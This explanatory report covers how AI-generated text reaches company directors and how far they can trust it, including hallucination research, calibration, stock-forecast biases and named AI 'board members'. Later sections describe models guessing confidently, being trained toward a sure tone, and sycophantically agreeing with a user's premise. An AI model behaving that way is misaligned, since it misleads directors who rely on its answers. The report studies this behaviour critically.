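# How AI-generated answers are explained to company directors, and how far directors should trust them

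## What directors need from an explanation, and what an AI system supplies

Directors hold final authority over a company's affairs, but they decide mostly from documents that other people have written. Some of the wording, figures and analysis in those documents now comes from artificial intelligence, usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which produces text in reply to a written request. A manager might use one to summarise a contract, then put the summary in a paper that directors read before they vote. Most of those directors cannot judge the model's technical quality, so they have to rely on the information supplied with the answer about its source, how likely it is to be wrong and who has checked it.

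### What a board decides, and who sits on it

The *G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance*, last revised in 2023, describe the work of boards. Boards guide strategy, review annual budgets and oversee large investments and acquisitions. They choose the chief executive, and sometimes dismiss one. They also oversee how much risk the company takes and answer for the integrity of its accounts. Managers run the business. They draw up a proposal, the board approves, changes or rejects it, and the managers carry out the board's decision.

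An executive director is a manager who also has a seat on the board, typically the chief executive or the head of finance. A non-executive director oversees management but does not run the company day to day. In Britain and the United States, both sit on a single board, while some other countries, such as Germany, have a management board of executives and a separate supervisory board above it. The Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024*, written for companies listed in Britain, recommends that independent non-executives make up at least half the board, excluding the chair. Independence means, roughly, no recent job with the company, no significant business with it and no close family tie to its directors or advisers. Under the code, non-executives should provide "constructive challenge", and a company that departs from one of the code's provisions has to explain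 why.

Non-executive directors work part-time. Those at banks supervised by the European Central Bank declare an average of 28 days a year for the role, with individual figures ranging from 10 to 60, according to the ECB's *Report on declared time commitment of non-executive directors in the SSM* (2026). The SSM is the European system of joint bank supervision. These directors hold an average of four directorships. The data come from about 4,200 assessments, but nobody measured the time. Directors gave the figures while the supervisor was deciding whether they were fit for the post, so the real number could well be lower.

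### Why directors depend on the board pack

Managers write nearly all of the board pack, the set of papers that directors receive before a meeting. In *Using AI in the Boardroom* (2025), DeNicola, Berlin and Smilowitz of the accountancy firm PwC describe the awkwardness of a board getting its information from the people it oversees. Economists call this an agency problem, in which one person acts on behalf of another but knows more and may have different interests.

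The gap can appear even when everyone acts in good faith. *Are boards designed to fail?* (2016), a review of research on how boards monitor managers, looks beyond incentives and ability to the work of obtaining, processing and sharing information. An honest finance director who has lived with a project for a year knows many things about it that don't fit into an eight-page paper, and the non-executive who reads that paper cannot tell which of the missing details mattered.

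Board packs are also long. *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026), a guide from the British institute for company secretaries and the firm Board Intelligence, puts the average pack at 220 pages in 2025, up 27 per cent since 2019. Reading that much would take seven to 20 hours. Directors reportedly spend about four, or 65 seconds a page, including charts and tables. The head of Australia's companies regulator has spoken of packs of 200 to 900 pages, and four hours on the longest would leave 16 seconds a page. *AI use by directors and boards*, a guide from the Australian directors' institute (AICD), repeats that range.

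These numbers call for some caution, because Board Intelligence earns its money from board reporting and so gains if packs look unmanageable, and the guide itself presents the four-hour figure as hearsay. But *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) presents a similar picture, based on the filings of large American companies and interviews with directors. A typical board at these companies has ten members and meets about eight times a year. Directors face hundreds of pages of dense material before a meeting, and overloaded directors rely on mental shortcuts and put less effort into learning about unfamiliar subjects. One of those shortcuts is probably to trust a paper because it is well written.

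Board packs often seem to go out without anyone having checked their content. One participant in the discussions behind Pantelides's guide belonged to a team that assembles the papers without reviewing them. Checking the content falls to the executive who sponsors the paper, "which they don't have time to do generally". That is one person's remark about one company, but under such an arrangement an error from any source, human or machine, could reach a vote undetected.

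Directors need papers that let them judge a proposal without redoing the work behind it. The FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) says papers should be accurate, clear and up to date, include a summary, and make plain what the director has to do. More usefully, it adds that for significant decisions the paper can describe how managers developed the proposal and who challenged it, so that directors who took no part can assess the process before the merits. Pantelides wants authors to state how confident they are and why. The OECD wants board members to know the possible shortcomings of any complex risk models the company relies on. None of this advice requires a director to understand the mathematics, but it does require an author who can give an honest account of how the answer came about, which is difficult when the text is AI-generated.

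### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the model on an enormous quantity of text. They have it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), compare the prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjust the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. Over trillions of repetitions, the model learns grammar and style. It also learns many facts, because it is difficult to predict the next line of an accounting textbook without learning some accounting.

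Developers then train the model further by showing it examples of good answers. They also reward it for answers that human or automated judges prefer and for correct solutions to problems in fields such as mathematics and programming. The finished model therefore does much more than imitate the average web page.

When a user types a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the conversation so far. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. After "The notice period is", for example, the model might give "six" a probability of 70 per cent, "twelve" 15 per cent and "three" 8 per cent. If the text in front of the model includes the contract, the contract's own number will normally get a much higher probability than any other. If the contract is missing, the more probable numbers are those usually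 found in such contracts. In both cases the output is a fluent sentence containing a number. Many current models also generate lengthy working before they reply, which helps considerably on problems with several steps.

Most business tools now add other software to the model. With web search, the model generates a query, a search engine runs it, and the results are added to the text the model continues from. Document retrieval works similarly on the company's own files. A program finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and adds them to that text. For calculations, the model can write a short program, which an ordinary computer then runs. The arithmetic will be exact, but the result will be unreliable if the formula or data is wrong. A search can also return last year's contract instead of this year's.

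Besides helping with accuracy, these additions give a director something to check. If a manager asks a bare model how it arrived at a figure, it generates more text, which may describe the computation well or badly, and the manager can't tell which from the reply alone. But a person can open and inspect a retrieved passage or a saved program. These items are part of the answer's provenance, the record of where a statement came from: the source, the tool, the prompt and the person who checked it. An AI system can supply part of that record if someone has set it up to do so and kept the results, but the company has to supply the name of the person who checked the answer.

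### Plausible output and correct output

Take an invented case. A manufacturer is thinking of closing a factory, and the closure would mean ending a long-term supply contract. A manager has an AI system summarise the contract for the board paper. One version of the summary contains this sentence:

*The company may end the Northfield agreement on six months' notice, and no termination fee applies.*

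Another version contains this one:

*The company may end the Northfield agreement on six months' notice, and a termination fee of £4 million applies.*

If the contract does provide for the fee, the "no fee" sentence is false and the other is true, but directors can't tell that from reading the two sentences, however carefully, because both are grammatical and equally confident in tone. General business experience doesn't help much either, since contracts with and without fees are both common. The directors would have to check the relevant clause in the contract, which most of them will never open.

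Both sentences are plausible output, meaning that they read as competent and fit what the reader expects, whether or not they are true. Only the sentence with the fee is correct output, meaning that its claims match the facts, the source documents or a valid calculation. The "no fee" sentence is a hallucination, the usual word for a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. A good model's output is very often both plausible and correct, but a director reading a paper can easily tell whether it is plausible and can hardly tell whether it is correct. Tidier headings and a more confident style make a paper more plausible without making it more correct.

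The online version of the Financial Reporting Council's governance code carries a warning that an AI tool converted it from the official PDF and that no human has verified the result. If the conversion had changed "at least half the board" to "at least a third of the board", readers could not detect the error from the wording, which would read just as smoothly. From the warning, they can learn how the text was produced, whether anyone checked it, and where to find the official version. Few board papers with AI-generated passages are likely to disclose this much.

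### Accepting and rejecting: four outcomes

A board can accept or reject an AI-generated answer, and the answer can be right or wrong. For the Northfield contract, that gives the following possibilities.

| | The answer is right ("£4 million fee") | The answer is wrong ("no fee") |
|---|---|---|
| **The board accepts it** | The closure budget includes the fee. | Over-reliance: the budget is £4 million short. |
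| **The board rejects it** | Under-reliance: the board keeps an older estimate without the fee, and the budget is £4 million short. | A lawyer rereads the contract and finds the fee. |

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, or giving it more weight than its accuracy justifies. If a tool misreads one contract in three and the board commits £4 million based on its summary without checking further, the board has over-relied on it even if the summary is right. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring AI output that is right and would have improved the decision. It gets less attention, perhaps because a board that ignores good advice seldom finds out, but in the table both errors leave the company with the same budget shortfall.

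A director can have a single important sentence checked cheaply. Suppose a lawyer charges £400 to read a contract clause and is certain to spot any mistake, and an undetected mistake would cost £4 million. The check is then worth paying for if the chance of a mistake is more than one in ten thousand (£400 divided by £4 million). Hardly any person or AI system makes mistakes about contracts that rarely.

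If each of the 220 pages in a whole pack contains ten factual statements, checking all 2,200 at the same price would cost £880,000 per meeting. A board therefore has to take most of what it reads on trust, as it always has, and directors need to decide how much to trust a given answer.

That depends partly on how good the tools are, and by late 2026 they are very good. The strongest models do a large share of the analysis, drafting and programming that would take a skilled professional hours, and a director whose opinion of AI is based on the chatbots of 2023 will badly underrate them. They still misreport sources and miss things that an expert would catch. How often this happens depends on the model, the task, and whether the model had the right documents.

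If, for illustration, AI wrote all 2,200 statements in the pack and 98 per cent were correct, 44 would be false and would look like the rest. A board that accepted the whole pack would accept those 44 too, but rejecting it all would also discard 2,156 true statements and leave the board without an informed basis for a decision.

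## How AI output reaches the boardroom

AI-generated text can reach a director in four ways. Managers may use a model to write the board papers, or a director may run the finished papers through one before the meeting. A whole board may share a tool, often one built into the software that delivers its papers. Some companies present an AI system as an adviser to the board, an observer or even a member. At a company that uses AI heavily, a single sentence may pass through two or three models before the board votes.

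### Managers write the papers with AI

Directors are least likely to notice AI when managers use it to prepare board papers, because they still receive a paper with a manager's name on it. The manager gives the model a request and some source documents, such as a contract, a spreadsheet or last quarter's paper. The model returns a summary or a draft, which the manager edits. The manager can go back to the source documents, but the directors normally get neither those nor the request, and they don't see what the model wrote before the manager changed it.

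Suppose the £4 million fee in the Northfield agreement is in a schedule at the back of a 60-page contract. Directors could miss it for any of four reasons. The manager may upload the contract without the schedule. The model may leave out the fee even when it has the schedule. The manager may cut the sentence about the fee to shorten the paper. The executive who sponsors the paper may omit the fee from the opening summary, which is all that some directors will read. Only the second is a mistake by the AI system, so a director who asks whether AI wrote the paper would learn nothing about the other three.

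Short qualifications, such as "if the buyer consents", are probably the easiest things to lose, since a paragraph reads well without them. Suppose, for illustration, that the model's summary, the manager's edit and the executive's opening summary each keep 90 per cent of the qualifications that reach them. About 73 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) would then survive all three. A careful manager can restore something the model dropped, but each round of shortening could remove an important condition.

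Nobody seems to have good figures on how many board papers managers write with AI. In a 2026 lecture, *Corporate responsibility and directors’ duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, Andrew Bell, the chief justice of New South Wales, cites a March 2025 survey by Britain's Institute of Directors. It found that 62.5 per cent of business leaders used AI at work, about half of them only "sometimes". The survey covers all their work, not just board papers, and is more than a year and a half old. The tools have improved a lot since then, so a director in late 2026 should probably assume that AI was used to prepare some of the board pack, whether or not it is labelled.

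### A director summarises the pack

A director who has four hours to read a 220-page pack can upload it to an AI model and ask for the main points, or for questions to put to management. Within a minute, the model produces a page or two of text. The director has the papers that the model summarised, so errors should in principle be easy to catch, but the director asked for a summary because there was no time to read the papers.

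A two-page summary of a 220-page pack is less than a hundredth of its length, so it must leave out almost everything. The director's concerns can't guide what the model keeps unless the director states them. The model also has only the pack to work from, so if a manager's paper omits the Northfield fee, the summary will almost certainly omit it too, however good the model is. Narrower requests lose less information. For example, a director can ask which papers mention termination fees, and on which pages, and then read those pages.

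Other directors may not know that any of this has happened. Two of them could arrive with different summaries of the same paper, each believing they have read the same thing, and the chair could not tell. The company may not know either. Shadow use is the use of AI tools that a company has not approved or does not know about, such as when a director pastes a confidential paper into a personal chatbot account. Bell distinguishes such public tools from private systems, where a company can tightly control data and security. AICD's *Insights snapshot* (2026) treats using public tools on board packs and relying on summaries of unread papers as red flags.

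Still, AI can add information as well as lose it. Stanislav Shekshnia, a professor at the business school INSEAD, interviewed 50 directors about their use of AI. According to The Irish Times, some use it to find out more about the company and its competitors, and one uses ChatGPT during meetings to suggest alternatives to managers' proposals. Joanne McEnteggart works for IQ-EQ, a firm that administers about 30,000 board meetings a year. She told Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, about a director she has known for years who now asks questions they never would have asked before. These are anecdotes, but they describe a source of questions other than the managers who wrote the board papers, which non-executive directors badly need.

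### How many directors do this

The most striking figure comes from a 2026 survey of American directors, reported in Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*. The publication ran the survey with the Diligent Institute, part of a company that sells software for sharing board papers. Deloitte, the accountancy and consulting firm, surveyed companies, and Cooper and Morrison (2026) summarise the answers in *How boards are using AI today*. The Global Recruiter's *AI puts Board decision-making under pressure* (2026) describes another survey, from Board Intelligence, the British board-software firm that supplied the page counts for board packs.

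| Report | Who answered | Main results | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Board Member | 104 directors of US public companies, 2026 | 82% had used generative AI for board work in the past six months, up from 66% in September 2025. About 30% had used it to summarise board materials. 54% had no guidance on directors' use. | Diligent sells board software |
| Cooper and Morrison | 92 public and 14 private companies, July 2026 | Most were unsure whether their directors used AI. Nearly half of the public companies had not formally enabled it or set a standard for it. | Audit and consulting |
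| The Global Recruiter | Over 400 non-executives, chief executives and finance chiefs in the UK, US, Nordic countries and Middle East, June 2026 | 40% expected little or no change in how boards operate over the next five years. | Board software |

If Diligent is roughly right that four in five directors use AI, and much of that use is informal, one would expect Deloitte's finding that most companies don't know whether any of their directors use it. If eight members of a ten-person board had each asked a chatbot about a competitor, at home, on their own accounts, a survey of those directors would put AI use at 80 per cent. The company, having approved no tool and heard of no use, would answer "unsure", and both answers would be accurate.

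The 82 per cent includes any use for board work in six months, so a director who once looked up an unfamiliar term may count. The 30 per cent who had summarised board materials, about 31 people, is a better guide to how often directors read a model's version of their papers. Even if Diligent and its partner had picked their sample at random, chance could shift that figure by about nine percentage points either way. Directors who answer a survey about AI may also be keener on it than those who do not.

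Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Of the American directors, 49 per cent had heard of board members using publicly available tools for board work, yet 96 per cent knew of no one putting board materials into a tool outside the approved systems. Directors may use public chatbots for general research and keep board papers out of them. But if 31 directors had summarised board materials and only about four of the 104 knew of any use outside approved systems, then nearly all of the 31 must have used an approved tool or not counted their own conduct. Over half of the sample had no guidance on AI, so some may not have known which tools their company had approved.

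Both software firms sell an approved AI product, so they benefit from results that show directors rushing to use AI without rules. The 82 per cent may still be accurate, but it would be more convincing if a survey without such a sponsor supported it. The Board Intelligence survey doesn't provide that support, because its published results cover attitudes and decision-making. Its best-known AI figure, which Birchall cites, is that 49 per cent of directors say their board is reviewing which decisions humans should continue to make.

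Bell quotes a 2025 PwC survey of 638 American directors in which 35 per cent said their boards had incorporated AI into their oversight role. This figure isn't directly comparable with rates of personal use, because directors may use chatbots daily even if their board never discusses AI, or not use them at all on a board that oversees the company's AI. AICD describes Australian directors' use of AI as "cautious and limited", and mostly individual experimentation. In April 2026, Bell's researchers found no mention of generative AI in the published board charters of Australia's 21 largest listed companies.

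### The whole board uses one tool

With a shared tool, the company loads the current board pack, often with earlier packs and minutes, into a system that directors can question. The tool may add news and market data. It returns briefings, answers and suggested questions. All directors can usually open the original papers in the same system, and the company can keep a record of each question, who asked it and the answer given. This makes it much easier to trace where an answer came from than with a private chatbot account.

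A shared tool can still leave things out, because it can't use a document that nobody uploaded or that the user has no permission to see. The only originals in the system are the board's papers, and the Northfield contract itself may be on a lawyer's computer.

A mistake in a shared briefing also reaches everyone. Suppose the fee is in the pack, and any one summary has a 10 per cent chance of leaving it out. If ten directors made separate summaries and the omissions were independent, the chance that all ten would miss the fee would be one in ten billion (0.1¹⁰). If all ten rely on one briefing, the chance is 10 per cent. Real omissions would not be independent, because directors would be using similar models on the same papers, so separate summaries would reduce the risk by much less than this, though they would still reduce it. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors for the search firm Odgers,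 raised a related concern, telling Birchall that AI could become a new source of groupthink.

Diligent unveiled its product in this category, AI Board Member, in April 2026. *Diligent Debuts AI Board Member, Agentic GRC Workforce at Elevate 2026* (Bramwell, 2026) called it a secure AI assistant for directors, which is a better description than the name. A product video, *See AI Board Member in action* (2026), shows it writing personalised briefings from uploaded papers and market information, and tracking competitors between meetings. It also has "expert profiles" for raising questions from the point of view of, for example, a cyber specialist or an activist investor (a shareholder who buys into a company to press for changes). Diligent (2026) expected to make it generally available in the autumn.

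None of this involves a seat on a board, but the name makes people think of one. Diligent's chief executive told Birchall about a customer who said, half joking, that he would "immediately replace a couple of my board members with AI" and asked whether it could cost half as much as a director. The chief executive went on to describe more modest uses. At one company that makes many acquisitions, a director has the AI argue against every deal. That can be valuable, since people often dislike doing this themselves. But a model told to object will produce objections to good deals as well as bad ones, so the directors still have to judge whether a deal is good.

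Also in April 2026, *The Times* reported that Lloyds Banking Group was using a "board bot", the first that any company in the FTSE 100 index of large British companies had acknowledged. *Lloyds Trials AI “Boardroom Bot” in FTSE First*, by Quinn, quotes the supplier, Board Intelligence, describing "an AI adviser built specifically for corporate governance", and suggests that the system could soon have its own seat at the table, without a vote. Lloyds described its use more cautiously. Its corporate governance director told Retail Banker International (2026) that the bank was "trialling AI tools" to prepare better for discussions, and the same report says that the bank had so far mainly used the system to help executives prepare for meetings. Board Intelligence has also called the tool preparation support.

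For now, the Lloyds bot may affect non-executives mostly by helping executives prepare what they say and write, as any other AI tool used by managers might. Pippa Begg, who runs Board Intelligence, expects a later version to interrupt directors during a meeting when they seem to be falling into a trap. But she told Retail Banker International that giving AI a formal vote would be a "dangerous leap".

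### AI systems with a title

When a company gives an AI system a seat on its board, it is more useful to know who chooses the system's data and questions, and whether the board could ignore its answer, than what title it holds. Company announcements tend to focus on the title. Staff typically load the documents and set the instructions. The system then produces a score, a recommendation or a set of figures, sometimes during the discussion, when nobody has time to open a source document. Unless staff pass on the instructions and the underlying data, the directors receive only the conclusion.

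The best-known early case is VITAL, an algorithm for assessing life-science investments. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital fund, announced in 2014 that it had appointed VITAL to its board. Bana and Julka (2026) write in *The rise of AI board members* that VITAL evaluated more than 50 risk parameters and earned voting rights on investments. The Irish Times also reports that VITAL had a vote, but says it only performed calculations and made recommendations, which the human members then debated. The firm described VITAL as an observer, but said it would not decide to invest without the algorithm's support.

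The requirement for VITAL's approval matters more than its title. If the firm kept to that rule, VITAL had more power over what the fund bought than an ordinary director would have had, because it could block any investment, while a director with one vote out of five could be outvoted. It could not make the fund buy anything, however. VITAL was also a very different kind of system from today's language models, and it did not write persuasive prose.

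Several later appointments were to management rather than to boards. In October 2016, the Finnish technology company Tieto put a system called Alicia T. on the leadership team of a new data business, according to Fergana News. Marc Benioff, head of the American software company Salesforce, said in 2018 that its Einstein system took part in his regular staff meeting. In 2022, the Chinese games company NetDragon named Tang Yu, a "virtual humanoid robot", as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. The output of such systems might well have reached a parent company's directors, but only in the same way as other management information.

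In early 2024, International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi investment group, announced an AI observer called Aiden Insight. The title "observer" fits its role quite well, since the company said from the start that the system would not vote. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, describes it as following discussions, picking out themes and offering analysis in real time. According to Fergana News, the 2025 version added a news feed, analysis of the group's investments and a tool that answers questions about its financial indicators. These additions make Aiden Insight look more like the shared tools that Diligent and Board Intelligence sell.

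Also in 2024, the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales, an Australian industry body, appointed a "virtual adviser" named Alice Ing to its board. Bana and Julka attribute the choice to the system's ability to interpret property data. The title "adviser" is modest, but a human name and a place on the board may lead directors to give the system's answers more weight than they would give the same text in a search box. Fergana News lists other examples, including a humanoid robot that the American firm Realbotix made an adviser to its board and a virtual board that a Russian company offers to advise businesses.

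### SKAI in Kazakhstan

The boldest claim of this kind came from Samruk-Kazyna, the fund through which Kazakhstan's government owns much of the country's oil, rail and power industries. In October 2025 it announced that an AI system called SKAI had become a "digital independent member" of its board, with voting rights. Nurlan Zhakupov, then its chief executive, said in the announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), that technology and people were starting to make decisions together. Marabai (2025) told international readers in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that SKAI would vote on strategy, finance and governance.

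Parts of this can be verified. The fund's annual report, in the chapter *Board of Directors and its Committees*, says SKAI was elected on 26 September 2025 and attended six of the seven board meetings held after that. A note attributes members' absences to "objective reasons" but doesn't explain why SKAI missed a meeting. Birchall's article also quotes Zhakupov as saying that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting.

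Whether SKAI is an independent director is more doubtful. Ospanov, a Kazakh lawyer, found that the fund had told the stock exchange that SKAI was elected as an independent director. But *Board of Directors*, another of the fund's publications, lists eight board members and four independent directors, all four of them human. In a draft prospectus for the national railway, which the fund owns, the section *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* lists SKAI separately from the independent directors, as "an additional member on a pilot basis". Birchall reports that the country's financial regulator considers the appointment unlawful.

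SKAI also depends on people at every step. The fund gave it all board documents since 2008, and it runs on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM. Ospanov points out that someone has to upload the papers for each meeting and set up the system's participation. He also asks who would sign its ballot when the board votes in writing without gathering, as Samruk-Kazyna's board did for 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025. Whoever writes SKAI's prompts can also influence its vote. Vyacheslav Polovinko, a media analyst, told Fergana News that people would set these prompts and that outsiders would never learn the wording.

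The government's account of SKAI's first meeting, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), gives the best view of what the system contributed. It describes a report on purchases from Kazakh producers and mentions SKAI's voting rights, but describes no vote. The purchases had risen by 75 per cent in a year, from 411 billion tenge under 414 contracts with 516 producers in the same months of 2024 to 721 billion tenge under 7,227 contracts with 497 producers.

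The 75 per cent is right, since 721 divided by 411 is about 1.75. But 414 contracts with 516 producers would mean that some contracts covered more than one producer, and that the average contract shrank from about 990 million tenge to about 100 million in a single year. It seems more likely that the 2024 figure lost its last digit. If the true number was around 4,140, the average would be about 100 million in both years. The error could have come from the fund's data, from SKAI or from the official who wrote up the meeting, and the published account doesn't show which.

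## Why a wrong answer can read like a right one

In the account of SKAI's first meeting, the sentence about 414 contracts with 516 producers reads well and looks suspicious only when you do the calculation. Errors from a language model are usually this hard to notice by reading alone. The model learns grammar, layout and the tone of a board paper from patterns that recur millions of times in its training text. That text may contain only one example of a particular date or contract clause, or none, but the model writes these details as fluently as everything around them.

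### Why a model guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short article about the same research, compares this to labelling photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs because they look different in consistent ways, but no number of photographs will teach it to work out a pet's birthday from its picture, because there is no pattern to find. A model can learn spelling because it also follows consistent patterns, but a termination fee is more like the birthday, with little pattern to predict it from.

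The paper makes this precise by using the model as a sorter. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half plausible but false. Count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and as false otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

rate of false statements generated ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − calibration gap

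The calibration gap is roughly how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text, and it is normally small after the first stage of training. If a birthday never appears in that text, sorting the right date from wrong ones is close to a coin toss, so the model makes sorting mistakes about half the time. The middle term is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates and hardly any valid answers. The model will therefore get nearly all such birthdays wrong unless it has learned to reply "I don't know".

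A related result covers facts that appear only once. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after this stage. It rarely gets capital cities wrong, because they appear many times. A private contract like Northfield's probably never appears in the training text, so the model has to guess its terms unless it is given the document.

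Developers can train a model not to guess in the later stages of training, and to some extent they do. But they judge progress by benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

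OpenAI gives results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The points in the last two rows are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| | o4-mini (older) | gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions if a wrong answer costs nothing | 24 | 22 |
| Points per 100 questions if a wrong answer costs one point | −51 | −4 |

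By the usual score, o4-mini wins narrowly, although three-quarters of its answers were wrong. With even a one-point penalty it loses badly.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the version published in *Nature*) proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing is better than not answering only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50 per cent for a one-point penalty and 90 per cent for a nine-point one, but zero on the usual benchmarks, which don't penalise wrong answers. In the Northfield example, where a £400 check could prevent a £4 million mistake, it would be about 99.99 per cent.

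They tried this on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined to answer more often when the instructions announced a higher penalty, but with penalties of three and nine points, all four still finished with negative scores. They would have done better to refuse every question. Having each model answer twice, and withhold the answer if the two versions disagreed, reduced errors, but it also cut right answers, which makes the fix unattractive to a developer who wants to top a leaderboard.

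The mathematics of the first stage looks solid. The claim that benchmarks lead models to keep guessing rests more on reasoning about incentives, since the experiment changed the instructions given to finished models, not their training. Still, most of the authors worked at OpenAI, so they should know what developers try to improve. They also reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable, because a program could avoid it by looking up a fixed list of answers and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be of little use to a board with a new problem.

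### Calibration and the tone of an answer

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of rain, it rains on about 80 per cent of those days.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. A tester collects answers that come with a confidence figure, groups those with similar confidence, and works out what share of each group was right. Then:

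ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |aᵢ − cᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of answers in group i and N is the total number of answers. The share of the group that was right is aᵢ, and cᵢ is the group's average stated confidence. The sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a company checks 100 AI-generated claims and gets these results:

| Stated confidence | Claims | True | Accuracy | Gap | Share of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
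| 95% | 50 | 42 | 84% | 11 points | 5.5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 60% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 5 points | 1.0 point |

The ECE is 6.5 percentage points, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is largest for the claims that directors would be most inclined to accept. Of the 50 claims made with 95 per cent confidence, two or three should be false, but eight are. A low ECE also does not mean that a model is accurate. A model that answers every yes-or-no question with 50 per cent confidence and gets half of them right has an ECE of zero, but is no more accurate than guessing.

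After the first stage of training, models are often well calibrated, at least on multiple-choice questions, meaning that the probability they assign to an answer closely matches how often such answers are correct. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the match was close after this stage but worse after reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward preferred answers.

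Even when a model's probabilities are well calibrated, its wording may not show them. In the earlier example, the model gave "six" a 70 per cent chance of coming next after "The notice period is". The software picks "six", and the reader sees only *The notice period is six months*. Whether the model generates "probably six months" instead depends on which phrasing its training has favoured. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. Training can therefore reward a model for sounding sure whether or not its probabilities justify it.

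The probability of a word is also different from the probability that a claim is true. A model might split its probability between "six months" and "half a year", making each phrase look doubtful although both give the same notice period. If a user asks how sure the model is, the percentage in the reply is itself generated text. It may still be informative, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and can assess their own answers. But a company would have to test this on the kind of questions it asks before relying much on the percentage.

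### Optimism and extrapolation in stock forecasts

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, ran such a test on financial forecasts, mostly with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They picked 500 cases at random, each one share in one month between 1926 and 2023. They gave the model up to ten years of earlier monthly returns, without the company's name, and asked it to forecast the next month's return. They also asked for a low figure that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

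If the model were well calibrated, 80 per cent of the results would have fallen between the two figures, but only about 69 per cent did. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of past returns would have captured 78 per cent. The average forecast was also too optimistic, at 2.0 per cent a month. Actual returns averaged 1.38 per cent a month in the data the model had and 1.12 per cent in the month that followed. Yet most of the misses were above the high figure, which 19 per cent of results exceeded. The model overestimated the typical month and underestimated how often a share jumps.

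People can be much worse than a model at setting such ranges. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, a summary of a talk by Green, mentions an earlier survey in which executives gave ranges for stock market returns that were meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time, but only 36 per cent of results fell inside them. The executives' task was different from the model's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a board that rejects a model's range in favour of an executive's hunch may well end up with a less reliable estimate.

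Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o enter 1,283 past forecasting contests, in which people had ranked ten shares by how well they expected them to do the next week. Given twelve weeks of returns for each share, the model put more than ten times as much weight on the latest week as on the week before, while the human contestants put about three times as much. Shares that have just done well tend to do slightly worse the next week, so the shares the model ranked higher did worse on average. Its average stated confidence in its rankings was 73 per cent, and adjusting the forecasts for its stated confidence did not make them more accurate.

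According to Markus' Academy, the models cited recent trends to justify their predictions. That is the kind of reason a director would expect. Chen and colleagues tried several prompts to correct the problem, including ones that asked for step-by-step reasoning or told the model to avoid known biases. The best one had the model reflect on research about extrapolation and then rewrite its own prompt, but it removed only about 30 per cent of the effect.

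The more worrying result for boards is that the model showed much the same pattern when the researchers relabelled the same numbers as quarterly changes in cash flow. Extrapolating is sometimes reasonable, since a company's sales often follow their recent trend, but the model extrapolated even from simulated returns that tended to reverse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro made forecasts for the whole market similar to GPT-4o's. All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to newer models.

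### Agreeing with a flawed premise

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or favour what they seem to want. Developers don't intend it, but *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* explains that the people who rate a model's answers in training tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training partly rewards agreement rather than accuracy. A manager who already wants to close a factory may therefore get an analysis that supports closing it.

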